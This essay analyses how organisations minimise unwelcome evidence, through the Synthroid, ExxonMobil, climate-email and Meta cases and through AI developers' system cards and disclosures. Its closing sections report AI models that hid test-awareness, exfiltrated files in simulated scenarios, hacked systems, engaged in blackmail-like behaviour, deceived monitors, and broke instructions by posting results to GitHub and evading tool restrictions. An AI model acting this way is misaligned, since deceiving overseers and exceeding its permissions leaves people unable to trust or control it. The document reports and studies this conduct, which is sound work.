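The researchers gave healthy volunteers larger doses than patients would take and followed them for 48 hours. The body takes 7.6 days to clear half a dose of levothyroxine (its half-life), so in 48 hours it would clear only about a sixth. Dong's patients took each preparation for more than five half-lives, long enough for their hormone levels to come within about 2 per cent of their final level. If the company worried that meals and missed tablets made Dong's trial unreliable, it should also have doubted that two days in healthy people could support conclusions about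 patients.

When the FDA objected to the article in 1994, Boots replied that the study was designed to detect a difference, not to test for equivalence. This is a fair distinction, because one clear difference in absorption can refute equivalence, while establishing equivalence takes much more. Berg and Mayor had made the same point in their article, writing that establishing equivalence would require a more complex study that measured several outcomes in patients with a well-controlled underactive thyroid.

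Dong's trial had the design that Knoll's own researchers had called for. Yet in July 1995 Knoll told the FDA that it knew of no such study, published or unpublished, and dismissed the UCSF work as worthless. The FDA disagreed, concluding in November 1996 that Knoll had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid. It noted that the company had not disclosed the results of a trial with this design.

### Why surprising results deserve harder scrutiny

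Boots could reply that it had expected Synthroid to win, as Dong had, and that any sensible scientist looks harder at a surprising result. Kaptchuk (2003), in *Effect of interpretive bias on research evidence*, agrees that it is reasonable to doubt evidence that conflicts with apparently well-confirmed principles, and to ask first whether the experiment went wrong. This is a serious problem for the swap test, because someone who reasons correctly can fail it.

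In a simplified example, 1,000 studies test different products, and experience suggests that 5 per cent of the products are harmful. Nine hundred of the studies are sound and always give the right answer. The other hundred have a serious hidden flaw and are as likely to report harm as not.

| | Report harm | Report no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 900 sound studies | 45 | 855 |
| 100 flawed studies | 50 | 50 |
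| Share that are flawed | 53% | 6% |

Before seeing a study's result, a reader should think there is a 10 per cent chance that the study is flawed. That chance falls to about 6 per cent if the study reports no harm and rises to 53 per cent if it reports harm. A scientist with limited time should therefore spend it checking the studies that report harm, even if nobody has money at stake.

But the same table also shows the limits of this suspicion. Of the 95 studies that report harm, 45 are sound, and two or three of the flawed ones will be right by luck. A report of harm therefore raises the chance that the product is harmful from 5 per cent to about 50 per cent. The study is probably flawed, but its result is still alarming, and a company that dismisses the result because of the probable flaw has made a mistake.

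Suspicion should also shrink when checks find nothing. Suppose a review catches four in five flawed studies. Of the 50 flawed studies that report harm, ten would survive one review and two would survive a second. Together with the 45 sound studies, that leaves 47, so the chance that a surviving study is flawed is about 4 per cent, lower than before anyone saw the result. Boots was entitled to be suspicious of the trial in early 1991. Knoll still called it worthless in 1995, after two university investigations and reviews by five experts for JAMA.

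The calculation does not include what a result would cost the company. If half of the products were harmful instead of 5 per cent, reports of harm and safety would be equally surprising, and one in ten studies of either kind would be flawed. The argument justifies closer scrutiny of surprising results, so it helps a company only when the company had good reason not to expect the results it dislikes.

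### How scientists judge results they do not believe

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) describes the best-known experiments on this question. Koehler gave 297 advanced science students false background papers on made-up issues, to instil beliefs of different strengths, and then asked them to judge research reports. The students rated the research as better when it agreed with their new beliefs, especially when those beliefs were strong. They had no money or reputation at stake in these issues.

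Koehler also surveyed scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception (ESP). The blogger ersby (2013) reports in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* that Koehler sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38 and 30 per cent replied. Respondents assessed an invented telepathy experiment. Koehler varied both its result and its quality, for example by changing how well the experimenters kept the sender and receiver apart. Both groups gave higher ratings when the result agreed with their beliefs. The effect was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, although the difference was only marginally significant.

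Koehler thinks this pattern may be defensible on a Bayesian analysis. A sceptic who is almost certain that telepathy does not exist should be more suspicious of a study that finds it than a less confident person would be. MacCoun also accepts that some biased readings of evidence are defensible, as long as people make the conditions explicit.

In both of Koehler's studies, the effect was larger for general judgments, such as overall methodological quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. A scientist's beliefs can more easily influence a vague verdict than an answer to a narrow question. A company's claim that a study "has methodological weaknesses" therefore gives readers less reason to doubt the study than a claim that 17 patients lacked a required test, which someone can check.

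ESP research also includes a case where the sign would have misled an outsider. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that 100 people, guessing which of two on-screen curtains hid an erotic picture, were right 53.1 per cent of the time, significantly more often than chance. A sceptic who searched that experiment for flaws would probably have failed the swap test, since few people would have done the same if the guessers had scored 50 per cent. But the sceptic would have been right to doubt the result. *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results* (Eidels, 2023) describes a replication across ten laboratories in which 2,115 participants guessed correctly in 49.89 per cent of 37,836 trials.

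Uneven scrutiny is also common among people who are honest but mistaken. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments against what they already believe, and judge them weaker. In 1977, a large American trial found no significant difference in deaths between 286 patients who had heart bypass surgery and 310 who had medical treatment. Kaptchuk describes how supporters and opponents of the operation both wrote in to point out flaws, and each side chose the flaws that protected its own position. He calls it "rescue bias" when someone discounts data by finding faults selectively, and adds that people can often tell such bias from sound judgment only in hindsight.

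It can be rational to judge an unwelcome study more harshly, but it is an error to then count that judgment as new evidence for the belief that produced it. In the death-penalty experiment that MacCoun describes, supporters and opponents both became more extreme. The psychologists who ran it criticized participants for this error, not for the harsher judgment itself. A company makes the same error if it rejects a trial because its drug is known to be superior, and then cites the lack of good contrary trials as proof of superiority.

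### Telling reasonable suspicion from an excuse

The most useful evidence is what an organisation said before it knew the result. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) shows how results can affect reviewers' judgements of methods. In its experiment with 75 manuscript reviewers, one group judged the methods without seeing any results and gave them an average of 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.2 among reviewers who saw welcome results and 2.4 among those who saw unwelcome ones. The manuscript also contained an accidental error, which 25 per cent of reviewers with welcome results noticed, compared with 36 per cent of those with no results and 71 per cent of those with unwelcome ones.

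Masnick and Zimmerman (2007), in *Bias in Evaluating Research that Confirms or Disconfirms Prior Belief*, had the same people rate a study's methods before and after they saw its findings. Ratings rose when the findings confirmed what a reader believed and fell when they did not. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but outsiders can compare a reader's later opinion of the methods with one formed before the reader saw the results.

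Some journals now review a study's design and agree to publish it before anyone has collected data, which is called a registered report. The large ESP replication was one. Its principal investigators also completed a questionnaire on their belief in the paranormal, so readers could compare their prior beliefs with their findings. Boots's contract with Dong was similar. By signing it, the company accepted the design as a fair test, and it could have listed its reservations then. New problems come up during trials, so a late caveat is not automatically suspect, but the authors should explain why they could not have raised it earlier.

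Mahoney's reviewers also barely agreed about the methods. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they expected about 0.69 and achieved 0.03. If honest experts differ this much about the same manuscript, an outsider should read less into any single caveat that seems odd or exaggerated than into a consistent direction across many caveats.

An outsider can tell whether an organisation doubts a result because it is surprising or because it is unwelcome by looking at how it handles results that are surprising but welcome. Suppose the pesticide company's survey had found tremor half as common among sprayers as among other people. This would be at least as strange as finding it twice as common, because a pesticide has no obvious way to protect nerves. Scientists who distrust surprises would check the questionnaires for mistakes. If the company instead issued a press release about the pesticide's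 health benefits, it could no longer claim to treat all surprises alike.

Organisations also show how seriously they take a doubt by what they do about it. Early trials found that hormone replacement therapy did not reduce heart disease. Its advocates objected that the women in these trials already had heart disease too advanced to treat. Kaptchuk cites this as an example of explaining away an unwelcome result, and with hindsight he thinks people misread the evidence. The objection was still useful because a trial in healthy women could test it and prove the advocates wrong.

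Boots could likewise have paid for a second trial with the correct enrolment tests and controlled meals. In 1995 Knoll said it knew of no adequate study, even an unpublished one, which implies that it had not run one in the four and a half years since Dong's results arrived. The company did hire investigators to look for conflicts of interest among the UCSF researchers, who had none. A small organisation may be unable to afford the follow-up work needed to settle its own doubts, but a company with most of a $600 million market can.

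### Caveats on AI test results

AI developers face a version of this problem when they test a model's behaviour. They often place the model in an invented situation, such as a simulated office where it could steal files, and record what it does. If it behaves badly, they can say, perhaps correctly, that the situation was artificial and nothing like it would happen in real use. But if the model behaves well, the artificial situation is also a reason to doubt the result, because the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than it otherwise would.

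*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, gives Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as a warning from another industry. The software in the company's diesel cars detected the test and reduced emissions while it lasted, so a clean result was weak evidence of low emissions on the road. Volkswagen did this on purpose, but an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, which would also make a good result less reassuring.

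Two invented system cards show the difference this makes. Both developers ran the same two tests 100 times each. Their models, like many current ones, write out some of their reasoning before acting, and testers can read it.

| Result | First developer's caveat | Second developer's caveat |
|---|---|---|
| The model copied confidential files to an outside server in 8 runs | The scenario was artificial and is unlikely to occur in normal use | The scenario was artificial. In 5 of the 8 runs the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, but in 3 it did not |
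| The model never altered a safety log, although it could have done so unseen | None | In 61 runs the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, so the other 39 are the better guide to real use |

Everything the first developer wrote is true, but they use artificiality to discount only the alarming result. The second developer raises the same doubt about both results and shows readers how much it matters. If all 100 clean runs were informative, they would be good evidence that the model tampers with logs no more than about 3 per cent of the time. With only 39 informative runs, that limit rises to about 7 per cent. Even 7 per cent is too low if the model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it, and the second developer would do well to add that.

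A model may also produce an alarming result because it treats the scenario as fiction and plays the villain the story seems to call for. A developer who thinks this happened can make the scenario more realistic and run it again. The caveat was justified if the bad behaviour disappears, but the developer should withdraw it if the behaviour continues. Choosing which version to report after seeing both is a separate problem, because it changes the analysis once the results are known.

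Tests of a model's capabilities need different caveats for low and high scores. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, testers' failure to draw the ability out, or inadequate testing of safeguards that made the model refuse. Some developers have reported results only for models with safeguards, which makes the models look less dangerous than they might be if someone got around the safeguards. These problems all make a model seem safer than it is, so caveats about them belong with the reassuring results. A high score on a dangerous task raises other doubts, such as whether success in a laboratory exercise would carry over to the real world. A critic who only counts the caveats on each side can therefore misjudge an honest system card.

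Another common qualification is that safeguards caught the problem before it did any harm. MacCoun describes studies by Scott Plous in which people read about a nuclear breakdown that did not end in catastrophe. Opponents of the technology felt less safe afterwards, while supporters felt safer. Both interpretations are possible because such an event involves both a failure and a defence that worked. If a developer mentions only the defence, readers should ask whether the developer would be equally reassured by the same incident at a competitor.

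Writers may omit some caveats simply because they are rushed. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers produce these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with many teams under intense time pressure. But people in a hurry should forget caveats on alarming results about as often as on reassuring ones, so haste does not explain a consistently one-sided pattern.

The STREAM standard would make this pattern easier to check. It asks whether a report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. If a developer has announced that copying files in more than 5 of 100 runs would be alarming, it cannot easily dismiss 8 runs as an artefact of the scenario, because it knew about the scenario when it set the limit. The standard also asks developers to report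 notable disagreements over what the results mean. If some staff thought that the model had recognised a test, readers would learn of it even if the report's writers were unconvinced.

### Caveats against interest

When a developer attaches a caveat to a result it would like people to believe, this usually counts in favour of its honesty, because a company trying only to look good would have left the caveat out. Eidels raises a similar question about two researchers, Beatrice, who has spent her career defending one theory, and Alexander, who has defended its rival. If both publish equally rigorous experiments that support Alexander's theory, should Beatrice's count for more? Eidels thinks it is unfair to weigh identical results differently, but he also sees something compelling in a finding that contradicts its author's earlier work, and he leaves the question open.

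The experiments on scrutiny suggest that Beatrice probably looked harder for a mistake than Alexander did, because she did not want the result. Readers who cannot see how thoroughly each of them checked therefore have some reason to trust her result more, but that reason largely disappears if both publish their data and every check they made. Similarly, when a company qualifies its own good news, the caveat is evidence that somebody looked for problems. That evidence matters most when outsiders cannot check for themselves.

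A caveat about a favourable result, like any other caveat, should concern a weakness large enough to matter. A company can admit a trivial weakness in a favourable study to appear candid, and say nothing about a serious one.

It can also be hard to decide whose interest a caveat serves. Suppose a developer announces that its model now does a third of its research, and adds that it used the same model to make the estimate. This is a real limitation, since a model might estimate its own contribution inaccurately. For an investor who sees automated research as a commercial advantage, the caveat weakens an attractive claim, so it goes against the developer's interest. But for a regulator worried that humans are losing control of AI development, the caveat makes an alarming figure easier to discount, so the regulator should give the developer less credit for including it.

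## Differences between internal and public statements

One sign of strategic minimization is that an organisation's representatives tell the public something that conflicts with what they accept in private. Comparing caveats across a company's published studies can show that it expresses doubt unevenly, but not whether its scientists believed the caveats. Internal memos, emails and meeting notes sometimes show this, and they are usually the best record outsiders get of what people in the organisation believed.

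Differences between internal and public statements are easy to misread. Honest people are blunter with colleagues than in public, and they suggest ideas they later drop. Any large organisation also employs someone who disagrees with its official view. A critic with access to a million emails could find a few that seem to contradict almost any press release.

### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose a journalist obtains an email in which a toxicologist at a pesticide company writes, "The tremor thing looks real to me." The company's website says, "There is no proof that our product causes tremor." Before calling this a conflict, the journalist should check that both statements are about the same claim. "Looks real" might only mean that an observed difference in tremors is not due to chance, which can be true without proof of what caused it. The statements should also date from about the same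 time. If the toxicologist wrote in March and a larger survey in May found no difference, the company could honestly deny the problem in June.

Someone who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a pesticide causes tremor can truthfully say in a private email that it probably does and on the company's website that nobody has proved it. The website may still mislead, because most people reading it would put the chance far below 70 per cent. The person who wrote the email also has to represent the organisation. One toxicologist's hunch is not the company's view, though it becomes much more relevant if the head of research agreed, or if whoever wrote the website had read the email.

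### ExxonMobil's papers and advertisements

In 2015 journalists reported that Exxon had known about global warming for decades. ExxonMobil accused them of cherry-picking, published some of its internal documents and challenged the public to read them all. Supran and Oreskes (2017) took up the challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)*, comparing 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company they merged to form in 1999. The sample consisted of 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications, such as reports and speeches, and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the *New York Times* written in the style of opinion articles.

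Two researchers classified documents by whether their authors acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by humans. A document could fall into both categories or neither, and merely assuming that emissions cause warming counted as acknowledgment. One researcher classified every document. Both then independently classified a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall position 89 per cent of the time.

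The study treated the company's doubts about whether warming was real as reasonable up to 1990, and its doubts about whether humans caused it as reasonable up to 1995. It chose those dates because they were when the IPCC first reached each conclusion.

Of the documents that took a position, 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, while 81 per cent expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes also found discussion of stranded assets, meaning oil and gas reserves that might lose their value because of climate change or climate policy, in 24 documents. None of the advertorials mentioned them.

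The dates are the weakest part of this comparison. Only four of the 20 internal documents that took a position date from 1989 to 2004, when the advertorials appeared, so most of the private statements are older than the public ones. In many disputes a gap like this would help the company, because its views could have changed. But the evidence for human-caused warming grew stronger in the meantime, so the company had less reason to doubt it in 2000 than in 1982.

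ExxonMobil's peer-reviewed papers overlap in time with its advertorials, and the difference between the two is far too large to be chance. But the papers were public, so the evidence with the best-matched dates compares what the company told specialists with what it told newspaper readers. It does not show that the company kept anything secret. ExxonMobil defended itself by saying that its scientists had contributed to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles. In the Los Angeles Times' *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017), Supran and Oreskes called this defence a straw man, because they had never accused the company of hiding its research.

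A comparison should also use internal and public statements that address the same claim. In a 1982 internal document, Exxon's staff gave a best estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. They wrote in the same document that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming. Both statements were reasonable in 1982, because the first is a prediction and the second describes measurements. Someone could make Exxon look guilty or innocent by quoting only one of them.

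Internal and public statements differ less clearly on whether warming would be serious than on its cause. Of the 17 internal documents that took a position on seriousness, six acknowledged serious effects and eight both acknowledged and doubted them. The differences among the four kinds of document fell just short of conventional statistical significance. The evidence that ExxonMobil understated the damage it privately expected is therefore weaker than the evidence that it misrepresented the cause.

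### Objections to the ExxonMobil study

ExxonMobil responded in the same journal three years later. In *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Swarup (2020), a company vice-president, objected that the researchers had assessed less than 3 per cent of the available advertorials and had obscured the fact that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies.

In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that most of the advertorials had nothing to do with climate change. For an addendum to their study, they searched newspaper archives and examined 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether humans were causing warming, 28 (72 per cent) expressed doubt and eight (21 per cent) acknowledged that they were. They say this gives them even greater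 confidence. The larger sample makes it harder to accuse them of picking the worst advertisements, but the contrast also shrank slightly, since the share expressing doubt had been 81 per cent.

The objection about separate companies is more serious. Before the merger, the advertorials in the study were Mobil's and the internal documents were mostly Exxon's, so the advertorials cannot show that Exxon was insincere, and Exxon's memos cannot show what Mobil believed. Supran and Oreskes reply that they had attributed every advertorial to the right company, and that the merged company inherited its parents' legal and moral responsibility. This may settle who should answer for the advertorials, but not what anyone at Mobil thought.

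In a 1983 status report, Mobil's staff wrote that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C if natural feedbacks did not offset it. They noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Mobil therefore knew the mainstream estimates and the risk to its business, but the report's conditional wording does not show that it accepted the estimates. That defence does not cover statements made after Mobil merged with Exxon in 1999. In 2000, ExxonMobil told newspaper readers that climate models were "not yet capable of predicting Earth's global climate", while its own scientists' papers overwhelmingly accepted human-caused warming.

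Swarup also cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in this kind of content analysis. *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign*, a partisan opinion piece in The American Spectator, quotes her judgment that "the coding scheme shows bias". It adds that Oreskes tweeted in 2015, two years before the study, that of course Exxon had deliberately misled the public. Supran and Oreskes respond that ExxonMobil paid Neuendorf to write the review for its defence against lawsuits, that Swarup did not disclose the payment, and that no peer-reviewed journal has published the review. These are good reasons to check her criticism, but they don't show that it is wrong.

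Parts of the coding scheme look lopsided. The coders could record only doubt about whether people can solve climate change, so a hopeful advertorial could not offset a gloomy one. The study's authors decided each document's position themselves, and at least one of them already had a firm view. Their high rate of agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, but two people who expect the same result can make the same mistakes. The results would have been more convincing if the coders had not known where each passage had appeared.

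Bias is still unlikely to explain the main result. For the advertorials to match the internal documents, about 23 of the 28 classified as expressing doubt would actually have to acknowledge human-caused warming. Supran and Oreskes published the quotations behind each classification, so a critic could check whether that many are wrong.

### What ExxonMobil's own projections add

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) quantitatively evaluated every available projection of global warming that ExxonMobil's scientists documented between 1977 and 2003. Most were consistent with the temperatures that followed, and they were at least as skilful as the projections of independent academic and government models. The scientists also correctly rejected the prospect of a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable.

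*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, a conference abstract on the same work (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023), concludes that by the 1980s the company "already knew" how much warming its products were likely to cause. This goes slightly too far, because a forecast can turn out to be right even if the forecasters had little faith in it, and nobody in 1985 could compare one with the temperatures of 2020. The projections do show that ExxonMobil's scientists used climate models and got results similar to those of other scientists.

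Some of Exxon's public statements are hard to defend. In 2001 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that if people could not forecast the weather a week ahead, he would be suspicious of their ability to forecast the climate in a hundred years. Raymond clearly represented the company, and his remark concerned the same kind of forecast that its scientists were making at about that time, but we lack evidence that he had accepted their results. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses the company of "feigning ignorance". The study supports his claim that the company's data contradicted its statements, but "feigning" is a claim about what particular people believed.

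### The 2009 climate emails

In November 2009, someone published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In the most notorious one, written in 1999, the climatologist Phil Jones said he had used "Mike's Nature trick", referring to Michael Mann, to "hide the decline". Many people read the email as a confession that scientists were covering up global cooling.

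The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings. The growth of certain trees tracks temperature well until about 1960, but after that it suggests cooling, even though thermometers show warming. In a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) statement, Jones left out the later tree-ring values and continued the line with thermometer readings. His email was about this graph, not about whether the world was warming. The problem with the tree rings was already public, because his colleague Keith Briffa had described it in a scientific journal the year before.

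Another scientist, Kevin Trenberth, made much the same complaint in private and in public. He wrote privately that it was a "travesty" that researchers could not account for a recent lack of warming, which sounds like an admission. But he had also written, in a paper published that year, that scientists could not measure well enough where the planet's extra energy was going.

A House of Commons committee, a panel of scientists under Lord Oxburgh and a review led by the former civil servant Muir Russell examined the affair in 2010. None found that the researchers had falsified their results, and Russell's team concluded that their rigour and honesty were not in doubt. But it found the WMO graph misleading because Jones had not made plain that he had cut off one set of data and joined on another. It also criticised the scientists and the university for a consistent lack of openness. The email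 pointed to a missing caveat on a graph, which was a real fault but far smaller than the fraud people thought they had found.

Someone released the emails to embarrass the scientists. Even if each email was authentic, the selection could still mislead, as it could when the simulated propagandist passed on only some of the results. Readers could interpret the 1999 email correctly only by comparing it with the graph and the published research.

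### Meta's Project Mercury

Meta's own staff disagreed about what a study in Project Mercury had found. School districts and other plaintiffs suing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, described the project in a court filing that became public in November 2025. They say that in 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen to study people who gave up Facebook for a week. These people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less often.

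According to the plaintiffs, Meta then stopped the project and told its staff that negative media coverage of the company had tainted the results. One employee objected, writing that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared keeping quiet about it to how tobacco companies behaved. The plaintiffs add that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

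Meta replies that the study was a pilot, and that it ended the work because the pilot failed to remove expectation effects. People know when they have given up Facebook, and if they have read that it makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better and then report that they do. This is a real difficulty, because researchers can't give anyone a placebo for quitting Facebook.

The swap test does not settle whether Meta's objection was honest. Expecting to feel better after a week off Facebook would push people's results towards showing that Facebook is harmful. If they had felt no better, the same expectation would have made that result more convincing, so even an honest company would have had no reason to mention it as a weakness.

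The statement to Congress was also about something different from what the study measured. Researchers can learn little from a week without Facebook about how much harm years of using Meta's products do to teenage girls, and a company can have some evidence of a harm without being able to quantify it. The answer may still have been a half-truth, because a legislator who asked that question would surely have wanted to hear about the study.

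The plan for the pilot would be the best evidence for deciding between the two accounts, provided that someone wrote it before seeing the results. If the researchers had made controlling expectation effects a condition of continuing, Meta's explanation is probably true. If they had planned to tolerate such effects, and the objection first came up after the results, the plaintiffs have a much better case. A jury's verdict on whether Meta's products harmed a particular user would not show why the company stopped this study.

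The pilot's data might also help. If the researchers asked participants beforehand what they expected, they could check whether those who expected no benefit also felt better. If only the people who expected to feel better did, the result would fit Meta's explanation but would not prove it. Some people may expect to feel better without Facebook because it does make them unhappy.

### Warnings about risks that have already happened

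Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have to describe the risks investors face. A company can mislead them by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. "Hackers could gain access to our customers' data" is still true the day after a break-in, but most investors would assume that no break-in had happened.

The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has ruled twice on companies' risk warnings to investors. The Alphabet case (2021) concerned a software fault that had exposed private data from Google's social network, Google+. Google discovered the fault in 2018, and shareholders alleged that senior executives had received an internal memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially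 changed. The court held that a warning can mislead if it describes risks as merely possible when some have already materialised.

The Facebook case (2023) extended this reasoning. Facebook had warned that third parties could misuse its users' data, although it allegedly already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. The company argued that its reputation and business had not yet suffered the harm it was warning about. Most of the judges thought the warning could still mislead, since the misuse itself was no longer hypothetical. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

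In both cases the judges were deciding whether the shareholders could proceed with their claims, so they did not find that any executive had lied. The rule is still useful outside the courts, including for reading statements covered by newer laws against false statements by AI developers. When a company warns that something "could" happen, a reader can ask whether it already has. This avoids much of the difficulty of matching internal statements to public ones, because the internal memo describes the same event that the company presents as a possibility.

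### Anthropic's prospectus

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in the prospectus Anthropic filed in the autumn of 2026, before selling shares to the public, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. This length is weak evidence of candour, because companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

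Anthropic's more informative disclosures described several of these risks as things that had already happened, which Alphabet and Facebook had allegedly failed to do with their own risks. According to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, the company disclosed that four of its models had hacked into other organisations' systems. One of them gained administrator access, changed settings and read an individual's private information. Anthropic also told investors that some models had engaged in "behavior resembling blackmail". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic cited a 2025 incident in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool to try to break into about 30 targets.

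Other warnings in the prospectus are hypothetical. Anthropic said that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that AI might progress too fast for the company to evaluate new models and make them safe. An outsider cannot tell whether either had already happened, but the company's internal incident log and testing schedule might show it. For example, if Anthropic had already released a model without time to finish its usual tests, its warning about the pace of development would resemble Alphabet's warning about data.

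In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that in six months to a year an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. That warning is much more specific than the prospectus's statement that AI systems without enough safeguards "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

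It is hard to compare the speakers' confidence, even though both represent the company and made their statements only weeks apart. A lawyer can truthfully write that something "could" happen whether its probability is 1 per cent or 60 per cent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* mentions an Anthropic employee who put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent. An investor who reads only "could" cannot tell whether the company's leaders agree with that employee or think the odds are a thousand times smaller.

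thezvi is therefore right that the wording is mild, but this is weak evidence of a concealed belief. Amodei announced his fears to the whole world, including anyone thinking of buying the shares. The tobacco companies' private memos were damaging because their executives had said nothing of the kind in public.

The prospectus also seems to conflict with Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable. But thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that its core business plan is to have AI improve itself. The two are consistent if "we" means the whole industry, since a company can want everyone to slow down without being willing to do so alone. Amodei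 also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Still, someone who had read only the quoted line would probably expect more restraint than Anthropic has promised its investors.

### Whether AI is building AI

Amodei also claimed in a September essay that AI is now building AI. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. At first sight, the system card suggests that the process the essay describes as already under way has hardly begun.

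They can both be true, because speeding up part of a job does not speed up the whole job by the same amount. Suppose that developing a model takes 100 weeks of work, and that AI takes over half of it and does that half ten times faster. That half now takes 5 weeks, but people still need 50 weeks for the rest. The total falls to 55 weeks, so the pace rises by a factor of about 1.8. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, then

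speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI did half the work, the pace of research could at most double, however fast the AI became. If AI did 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, the pace would rise by a factor of about 3.6. The calculation assumes no other delays. In practice, researchers also wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, and writing code faster does not shorten that wait.

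"AI is building AI" is therefore compatible with almost any pace, while the system card's finding rules out the faster ones. The finding is more informative, but a reader might take "no sustained doubling" to mean that little had changed, when it still allows a lasting increase of 1.8 times, which would be enormous. The word "sustained" also leaves room for a doubling that lasted a few months. Anthropic could prevent these misunderstandings by giving its best estimate of the increase and a range around it.

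Like ExxonMobil's papers and advertorials, the essay and the system card are both public, so any difference between them is one of audience. But ExxonMobil was more reassuring to the general public than to specialists, whereas Anthropic was more alarming to the general public. If Anthropic was minimizing anything, it would have been in the system card. A finding of no doubling is convenient for a developer whose safety policy would require stronger safeguards after a doubling, and we can't tell from Amodei's essay whether the finding was honest. The best check would be what Anthropic's researchers privately estimated in the weeks before the system card came out. A typical estimate of 1.5 times would be consistent with both documents, but 2.5 times would be hard to reconcile with the system card.

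### Staff concerns at OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, reported serious worries inside Anthropic and OpenAI about their unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, these people said the most advanced internal systems had produced deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Several employees told Axios that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were.

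Much of this was already public. Inc. Russia reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed temporary halts in training and a delay to its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A few days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits across the industry. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, had said in September that the speed of development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so it could strengthen security.

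OpenAI and Anthropic had also published examples of models that broke their limits. *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα, describes a July report from OpenAI about an internal model that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment. The model then posted its work publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, although its instructions were to share the results on the workplace messaging service Slack. In October, Anthropic reported that its models had exploited software flaws, submitted real online forms and found ways around restrictions on data and tools. The company said the incidents had limited impact and did not involve customer data or internal systems.

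This reassurance is consistent with what staff told Axios. Anthropic was describing the damage done by past incidents, while the staff were worried about whether anyone could control stronger models in future. Both companies could have had only minor accidents so far and still be heading for a major one. The staff and their employers differ most clearly over what to do, since some employees want training to stop and neither company has agreed to that.

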